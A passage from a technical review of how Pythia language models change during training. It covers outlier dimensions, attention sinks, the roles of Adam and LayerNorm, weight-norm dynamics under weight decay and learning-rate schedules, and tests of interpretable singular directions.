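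Which dimensions become outliers is largely accidental, so if outliers have a function, many different dimensions can evidently serve it. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia 410M with different random seeds. The three largest dimensions at the token with the massive activations were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the run they followed closely, the largest dimensions were established by about step 4,000.

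### Frequent words and attention sinks

The clearest evidence that outlier dimensions have a function comes from the last layer. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ran 50,000 text fragments through eight models. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median activation was among the most extreme 1% of all activations in the layer. Pythia 12B had 36 such dimensions out of 5,120. Zeroing them cut its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 random dimensions made almost no difference. With only the 36 outliers left, the model predicted just 195 different tokens and chose "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments.

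They also traced how the outliers affect each token's score, which is the sum, over all dimensions, of the activation multiplied by that token's entry in the unembedding matrix. For the common tokens that the outliers favour, the 36 outlier dimensions contributed about as much as the other 5,084 together. This happened even when a rarer word was the right answer, so the other dimensions had to outweigh the outliers. The outliers therefore act like a constant bias towards common words. This is stronger evidence than zeroing alone because it directly measures what the outliers add to each score.

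| Training step of Pythia 12B | Outlier dimensions in the last layer | Accuracy | Accuracy with outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 4,000 | 38 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
| 16,000 | 22 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 41.1% | 35.7% |

At step 500 the model already overpredicted common words, though it had almost no outlier dimensions. The outliers appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and the model came to depend on them only later. Of the 38 outlier dimensions at step 4,000, only 11 were still outliers at the end of training.

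Three of the eight models (OPT-13B, Gemma 9B and Stable LM 12B) did not clearly follow this mechanism. It also cannot explain the outliers in the middle of the network that dominate Conjecture's plots, because most of the last-layer outlier dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers, and none of the models had massive activations in the last layer.

Most researchers explain the outliers in the middle layers by attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. An attention head's shares sum to one, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Sun and colleagues describe how massive activations can give the model a fixed vector to use as a default target for attention. When a few entries dominate a token's vector, normalization shrinks all the others, and the next block receives almost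 the same vector whichever token it was. This is close to the "large-scale bias or normalization role" that Conjecture had listed among its guesses for GPT-2.

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations cause attention sinks or the reverse. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that sinks appear only in layers after the massive activations begin, and treats the sinks as a consequence. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that sinks lead to massive activations during training. A token that many later tokens attend to also collects their gradients, and a larger activation reduces these gradients because normalization divides by the size of the vector. Directly weakening the gradients suppressed the massive activations but left the sinks in place.

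Sun and colleagues found that a small design change makes massive activations unnecessary. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. When they added a second normalization at the output of each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, sinks stayed about as common, and perplexity (a measure of prediction error) improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. Without weight decay, the largest activation reached 12,275 with no benefit. Massive activations may still be useful in ordinary transformers.

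*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model with an additional learned scale for each dimension. Outliers surged in the first tenth of training and then faded, possibly because the learned scales had grown large enough to replace them.

### Adam and LayerNorm

Conjecture's most specific hypothesis was that outliers come from an interaction between Adam and LayerNorm. Conjecture reported no experiment testing this, but others have since tested the role of each.

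Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, *m* for the gradient and *v* for its square, and changes the weight by −η*m*/(√*v* + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε a small constant. Because each weight has its own *v*, rotating the coordinates, training with Adam and rotating back produces a different model than training in the original coordinates. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so it produces the same model either way.

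Elhage and colleagues came to suspect Adam by elimination. They replaced LayerNorm with a version that has a single learned scale and so treats all coordinates alike, but the tails of the activations were as heavy as before or heavier. This ruled out LayerNorm's separate gains. They also ruled out rounding errors, which left Adam as the main remaining candidate, though they called this conclusion provisional. Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus then compared Adam with SGD directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with each optimizer. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

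Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, separated Adam's effect from that of attention sinks. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, applies a random rotation to the gradient, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. They also modified attention so that a head's attention weights can sum to less than one, which removes the need for a sink. The table gives their results for GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters and single-scale normalization. On the table's scale, a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, or an excess kurtosis of 0.

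| Optimizer | Attention | Kurtosis at first token | Kurtosis at other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | standard | 515 | 142 | 22.9 |
| Adam | modified | 175 | 144 | 22.7 |
| OrthoAdam | standard | 446 | 20 | 23.1 |
| OrthoAdam | modified | 10 | 7 | 22.8 |

Changing the optimizer removed most of the outliers at ordinary tokens but few of those at the first token. Changing attention reduced only the outliers at the first token. Outlier dimensions that persist across tokens seem to depend mainly on Adam, while massive activations at the first token also depend on attention sinks. Conjecture plotted the maximum over a whole batch, which probably reflects mainly the first token, so Adam and LayerNorm could explain only part of the plotted values.

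LayerNorm also matters, but experimental results conflict on how. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam and the modified attention but restored ordinary LayerNorm, average kurtosis went back up from 3 to 188. This suggests that LayerNorm's per-coordinate gains can favor particular coordinates even when the optimizer does not. But He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, found that the gains were not necessary for outliers to form under Adam. Of the normalizations they compared, one with no learned parameters produced the highest kurtosis.

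He and colleagues then varied the architecture and the optimizer together. They designed a block without the usual normalization layers, which scales down each block's contribution and normalizes only queries and keys. They also tried SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in rotated coordinates and updates the rotation during training. Their kurtosis measure is 1 when all dimensions are equally large. For models with 125 million parameters, trained at the same learning rate, the averages were:

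| | Adam | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard block with LayerNorm | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Block without it | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Either change removed most of the outliers, and none of the three altered models had a higher perplexity than the standard one. He et al. concluded that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalization layers and optimizers that scale each coordinate separately. Conjecture's hypothesis was essentially the same, but specific to LayerNorm. SOAP worked even with ordinary LayerNorm, while OrthoAdam did not in Kaul et al.'s test, so the role of the separate gains remains unsettled.

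McClendon and colleagues found signs of Adam's influence in Pythia itself. In the 410M model, they measured how strongly the gradient pushes the weights behind the large dimensions to keep growing. The raw push was about 0.0001, far too weak to offset a weight decay of 0.01. After Adam's scaling, the push was strong enough to offset the decay for the large dimensions but stayed near zero for random ones. This explains how the large dimensions as a group stay large, but not why some later collapse, since the ones that collapsed received a similar push.

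The largest test of the optimizer's role that McClendon and colleagues cite is *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training* (2025), in which Park and colleagues replaced Adam with an optimizer chosen to avoid favouring individual coordinates. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, more than three times as many as the Pythia models were trained on, and the usual outliers did not appear.

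## When things change: norms, learning rate and interpretable directions

Many of the trends in *Basic facts about language models during training* change between checkpoints 20 and 40. The norms of the MLP weights rise quickly, peak in that interval and then fall. The fall is smaller in larger models, and in the 1.4B model the norms mostly level off. The norms of the attention weights follow a similar pattern but differ more from block to block. At every model size, the QKV weights in the last blocks grow to much larger norms than those in earlier blocks, and Conjecture did not know why.

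The MLP biases rose and then leveled off well above their starting values. Biases usually start at zero, so training increases their norm, and developers often exempt them from weight decay, so nothing steadily pulls them back. This explains most of the pattern more simply than Conjecture's suggestions, which were that the network needs a larger scale than it starts with or that the biases somehow compensate for weight decay. The LayerNorm gains fell in block 0 and rose in later blocks, roughly in order of depth. The LayerNorm biases rose almost throughout training, and rose most in the early blocks.

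Conjecture also measured how far each matrix had moved from its first checkpoint. For the MLP and attention output matrices, this distance closely followed the norm, which is partly a matter of geometry. If *W*₀ is the starting matrix and *W* the current one, then

‖*W* − *W*₀‖² = ‖*W*‖² + ‖*W*₀‖² − 2⟨*W*, *W*₀⟩.

When *W* is much larger than *W*₀ and nearly at right angles to it, the last two terms are small and the distance almost equals the norm. The output matrices of the retrained Pythia models end up nearly at right angles to their initial values, so their distance curves add little information to the norm curves. The input matrix of block 0's MLP moved much less than the others, which Conjecture again attributed to its role as an extension of the embedding.

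The QKV weights behaved differently. In the 410M and 1.4B models, the weights in some blocks suddenly moved away from their initial values at checkpoint 20 and then levelled off. In the 1B model, the weights in a few blocks began to diverge at the same checkpoint but were still changing when training ended.

The token embeddings settled much earlier. Conjecture plotted the correlations between the embeddings of the first 256 tokens, which are mostly single characters, and found that digits and letters quickly formed groups that stayed stable. It suggested that much of the early fall in the loss comes from learning these embeddings, and that the model starts out as a "linear auto encoder". But an autoencoder reproduces its input, and a language model has to predict the next token. Using only its embedding and unembedding matrices, the model could learn which tokens tend to follow which.

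Conjecture used these results to divide training into a phase of rapid learning and a phase of slow refinement, in which norms level off or decline, but called the division "highly speculative". The timing could reflect how language models learn, or it could result from the settings EleutherAI chose for these runs.

### The learning-rate schedule

Conjecture suspected that checkpoint 20 might mark the end of warmup, the opening period when the learning rate climbs to its peak. A commenter from EleutherAI replied that warmup took the first 10% of training, which would end it at step 14,300. The rate then followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak. The commenter knew of nothing special about checkpoints 20 and 40.

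The 10% figure was probably wrong. Biderman and colleagues' configuration table lists a warmup of 0.01, or 1% of training, which ends at step 1,430. Two of EleutherAI's settings files for the retrained models, *70M-deduped.yml* and *1B deduped*, contain the same value. Conjecture studied the earlier v0 models, but Biderman and colleagues do not list warmup among the settings they changed between the releases. For the v0 models with half as many updates, 1% is 715 updates, which is also step 1,430 in the relabelled files. Warmup was therefore almost certainly over before EleutherAI saved the second checkpoint.

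With a 1% warmup, the learning rate is about 96% of its peak at checkpoint 20 and about 85% at checkpoint 40. This smooth decline would not make some QKV blocks jump. The schedule also cannot explain on its own why the two versions of the 1.4B model differ. According to the v0 model card, EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B*, models of the same size had the same settings whether they were trained on deduplicated or ordinary data. But in the addendum, Conjecture reported a much sharper shift at checkpoint 20 in the deduplicated model's QKV weights.

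The training text might explain the shared timing. The deduplicated models all saw the data in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text would have reached them at about the same checkpoint label. This is a guess, but researchers could check it because EleutherAI released tools for reconstructing the exact order of the training data.

The broad peak in the norms is easier to study because it also appears in the retrained models. Ding (2026), in *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*, tracked the MLP and attention output weights of the retrained models from 70M to 1B and found peaks at around steps 20,000 to 50,000. For the 160M and 410M models, each of these steps is one update, but in the v0 versions of these two models, steps labelled 20,000 to 40,000 were actually updates 10,000 to 20,000. The peak stayed in roughly the same part of training even though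 the number of updates had doubled, so reaching a fixed number of updates is unlikely to be what causes it.

The peak is also unlikely to come after a fixed amount of text. Ding trained a model with the 70M architecture on 8 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, repeated about 31 times. Its weights had almost stopped growing after 20,000 small-batch steps, or about 250 million tokens. The Pythia models had been trained on 42 billion tokens by checkpoint 20. The position of the peak therefore seems to depend at least partly on the training recipe. The Pythia models alone cannot show which part of the recipe matters, because they were all trained on the same amount of text with schedules of the same shape.

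### What weight decay can explain

Conjecture attributed the decline in MLP norms to weight decay. On its account, the weights start far too small for the data and grow quickly. Once the model's representations have stabilized, weight decay reduces the norms as long as performance doesn't suffer. Conjecture also suggested that the model might reduce the weight decay penalty by shrinking its weights and enlarging the LayerNorm parameters, which usually aren't subject to weight decay.

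This trick is possible for the matrices that read from LayerNorm, because halving such a matrix and doubling the LayerNorm gain and bias that feed it leaves the result unchanged. It isn't possible for the MLP output matrices, which also shrank, because they write straight into the residual stream. The idea fits the rising gains in later blocks but not the falling gains in block 0.

We can estimate how much weight decay could have shrunk the weights. In AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηδ, where η is the learning rate and δ the decay setting. If the gradient contributed nothing, the weights would be multiplied by e^(−*S*) over the whole run, where *S* is the sum of ηδ over all steps.

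EleutherAI's documents give different values for δ. The table in Biderman and colleagues' paper gives 0.01, while the settings files for the retrained 70M and 1B models give 0.1. The files are probably more reliable, since the paper refers readers to such files for the exact settings. Biderman and colleagues don't mention changing the weight decay after v0, so the older models probably used the same value. The estimates below use the peak learning rates from the v0 model card and a 1% warmup.

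| Model (v0) | Peak learning rate | Updates | *S* if δ = 0.01 | *S* if δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.0010 | 143,000 | 0.79 | 7.9 |
| 160M | 0.0006 | 71,500 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| 410M | 0.0003 | 71,500 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 1B | 0.0003 | 143,000 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| 1.4B | 0.0002 | 71,500 | 0.08 | 0.8 |

Whichever value is right, the 1.4B model had a tenth of the 70M model's accumulated shrinkage, because its learning rate was a fifth as high and it made half as many updates. The weaker decline in larger models may therefore have little to do with size itself. Comparing the 1B and 410M models would test this, because the 1B model had twice as much shrinkage. If weight decay controls the decline, the 1B model's norms should have fallen further, against the general trend with size.

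The retrained 70M model provides some evidence that δ is 0.1 rather than 0.01. Ding found that the typical size of its MLP and attention output weights peaked at about 0.035 near step 30,000 and ended at about 0.022, a fall of 37%. With δ = 0.01, weight decay could have reduced the weights by at most 39% over that period, so the gradient updates would have added almost nothing to their size in 113,000 steps. With δ = 0.1, weight decay alone would have removed more than 99%, so the updates must have offset about nine-tenths of the shrinkage. This is more plausible for a model that was still learning, and it fits what Ding measured in new training runs.

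For those runs, Ding split the change in the squared norm at each step into three parts:

change in ‖*W*‖² ≈ −2η⟨*W*, *û*⟩ + η²‖*û*‖² − 2ηδ‖*W*‖².

Here *û* is the gradient after Adam's averaging and scaling. The first part is positive when the update points in the same direction as the existing weights, which increases their norm. The second part is always positive, because even a step at right angles to the weights increases their norm slightly. The third part is weight decay. The table gives each part's share of the total, ignoring signs, for a model with the 70M architecture and weight decay set to 0.01.

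| Step | Growth along existing weights | Growth from step length | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 93.1% | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| 5,000 | 88.7% | 4.3% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 78.9% | 3.7% | 17.5% |
| 20,000 | 49.9% | 1.5% | 48.6% |

Early growth was consistent across four random seeds, with the first part supplying 88–94% of the total in each. As the weights grew, decay caught up with growth until the two nearly cancelled. This supports Conjecture's account of the rise and of why it stops. It is weaker evidence about the fall, because growth still slightly exceeded decay at step 20,000.

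Ding reconstructed the fall in the published 70M model from its checkpoints, since EleutherAI did not release the optimizer's running averages. The reconstruction matched the observed curve, but this does not confirm its assumption that δ = 0.01. It estimates growth by adding the assumed decay to the observed change in the weights, then subtracts the same decay to predict the norm. Almost any value of δ would therefore reproduce the curve.

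### A moving equilibrium

The falling learning rate may explain why the weights shrink after growth and decay have balanced. Ding cites a result by Fan and colleagues (2025) that, late in training, the size of the weights is proportional to √(η/δ). Pythia's learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak, so this equilibrium size falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The weights follow it with a delay of roughly 1/(ηδ) steps. With δ = 0.1 and the peak learning rate, the delay is 10,000 steps for the 70M model and 50,000 for the 1.4B model, which made only 71,500 updates in v0. The delay grows as the learning rate falls. This is consistent with the weights shrinking only modestly in the 70M model, by a factor of 1.6, and nearly levelling off in the 1.4B model.

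On this account, a lower learning rate is enough to make the norms fall, even if the representations haven't stabilized first. This also weakens another of Conjecture's suggestions, that norms still changing at the end of training might mean the Pythia models needed more training. Norms can keep changing as long as the learning rate does, whether or not the model has more to learn.

However, the equilibrium formula does not predict the exact size of the weights. Ding divided the final weight size by √(η/δ) and got 0.22 for the published 70M model and 1.51 for a new run with strong weight decay, so the constant of proportionality varied. Part of this gap comes from the assumed decay setting. With δ = 0.1, the published model's figure would be 0.70, which reduces the difference from sevenfold to about twofold.

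The training text also seems to affect how high the norms rise. When Ding continued training the published 70M model on Wikipedia articles, the typical weight size rose from 0.023 to 0.060, well above its earlier peak of 0.035. Ding suggested that updates from a single source move the weights in more consistent directions than updates from the varied text of the Pile. But the model also saw the two texts a different number of times, and a high learning rate could have increased the weights too. Without a matching run that continues on the Pile, how much of the increase came from the text is unknown. *Data Predictability Shapes Weibull Weight-Scale Growth in Transformer Training* (2026) follows this up with runs that start from the same model and use Wikipedia, web text and computer code, corrupted to vary how predictable the text is.

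### Interpretable directions

Conjecture used singular directions to study what a matrix has learned, which norms don't measure. Each singular value has a pair of these directions, one for the matrix's input and one for its output. Researchers can multiply a direction in the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the model's final state, to get a score for every token. If the highest-scoring tokens have something in common, such as all being names of months, the direction is interpretable.

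Conjecture did this for the MLP weights and for attention's OV circuits, which combine the value weights with the attention output matrix. It compared checkpoints with the finished model by counting exact matches between the top-20 token lists for the 30 strongest directions. According to *Basic facts about language models during training*, matches were rare until very late in training and then increased roughly exponentially. Larger models showed more similarity earlier.

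This test cannot show that the model's representations form late. Even if the directions changed at random throughout training, they would be closest to their final positions just before the end. The learning rate schedule strengthens this effect. Only about 2% of Pythia's total learning rate, summed over all steps, falls in the last tenth of training, so the weights can't move much and the last checkpoints should resemble each other. The larger models' lower learning rates could also explain some of their greater similarity.

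Singular directions are also unstable when their singular values are close. If two singular values are 5.01 and 5.00, a small change can reverse their order, so a test that matches directions by rank compares the wrong pair. The directions can also mix. Changing the entries that link them by 0.005, about a thousandth of either singular value, can turn both by 22.5 degrees. The token lists can then change even though the matrix does nearly the same thing. A left singular direction and its matching right one can also both change sign without changing the matrix, which replaces the highest-scoring tokens with the lowest-scoring ones.

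A fairer test would compare the whole space spanned by the 30 strongest directions. If the columns of *U* and *V* are these directions at two different checkpoints, the overlap is ‖*U*ᵀ*V*‖²/30. It equals 1 when the two sets span the same space, even if individual directions have swapped, mixed or changed sign. For two random sets in Pythia 160M's 768 dimensions, it would be about 0.04. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints, as well as each checkpoint with the last, would show whether the directions stabilise or only approach an arbitrary endpoint. Another approach is to use crosscoders, which learn one shared set of features from the activations of several checkpoints, so researchers can follow a feature through training without matching singular directions afterwards.

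Conjecture also read some of the token lists by hand. The early directions were consistently uninterpretable, even long after the weight histograms had changed shape. Interpretable directions eventually appeared, but their meanings drifted slowly. The first objection does not apply to these observations because they don't depend on the final checkpoint. However, they rely on the reader's judgment, and mixing between directions could produce the same drift. Conjecture acknowledged that singular directions might not be a good benchmark.

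### Other runs and other models

Conjecture was surprised by how consistent its results were across model sizes, and Millidge reported in the comments that the company's internal models behaved similarly. In the addendum, deduplicated and ordinary models also showed nearly the same patterns. In the 1.4B model's MLP, even the timing and size of the changes in individual blocks were often very similar. Conjecture concluded that the findings were probably robust to different initializations.

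The comparison probably did not test this. The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* gives 1234 as the random seed of the original Pythia models. The settings files for the retrained deduplicated 70M and 1B models don't specify a seed, so those runs presumably used the training software's default, which may well also be 1234. If the v0 models used the same seed, each pair started from identical weights, which would help explain why even individual blocks developed alike. The comparison would still show that the patterns hold when the training text changes.

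EleutherAI has since released the PolyPythias suite (2025), which allows a proper test. It adds 45 training runs, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M. At 160M it also includes three runs that change only the initial weights and three that change only the order of the data. Every run has a checkpoint from before training. Repeating Conjecture's measurements on the 160M runs could separate the effect of the starting weights from the effect of the text. For instance, if the QKV jump at checkpoint 20 came from a particular stretch of text, it should move when the data order changes and stay in place when only the initial weights change.

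Conjecture did not know how far its findings would apply to other architectures, because it had no comparable checkpoints for them. Ding's results suggest that the norms' behaviour is not specific to Pythia. A 70M model built like Meta's Llama, with a different normalization and MLP and no biases, had almost the same balance of growth and decay as the Pythia-style one, and the norms of its layers also rose and then declined. In both designs, deeper layers ended up with larger weights. Ding trained both models on the same text with the same optimizer, so the agreement could still come partly from the shared training setup.
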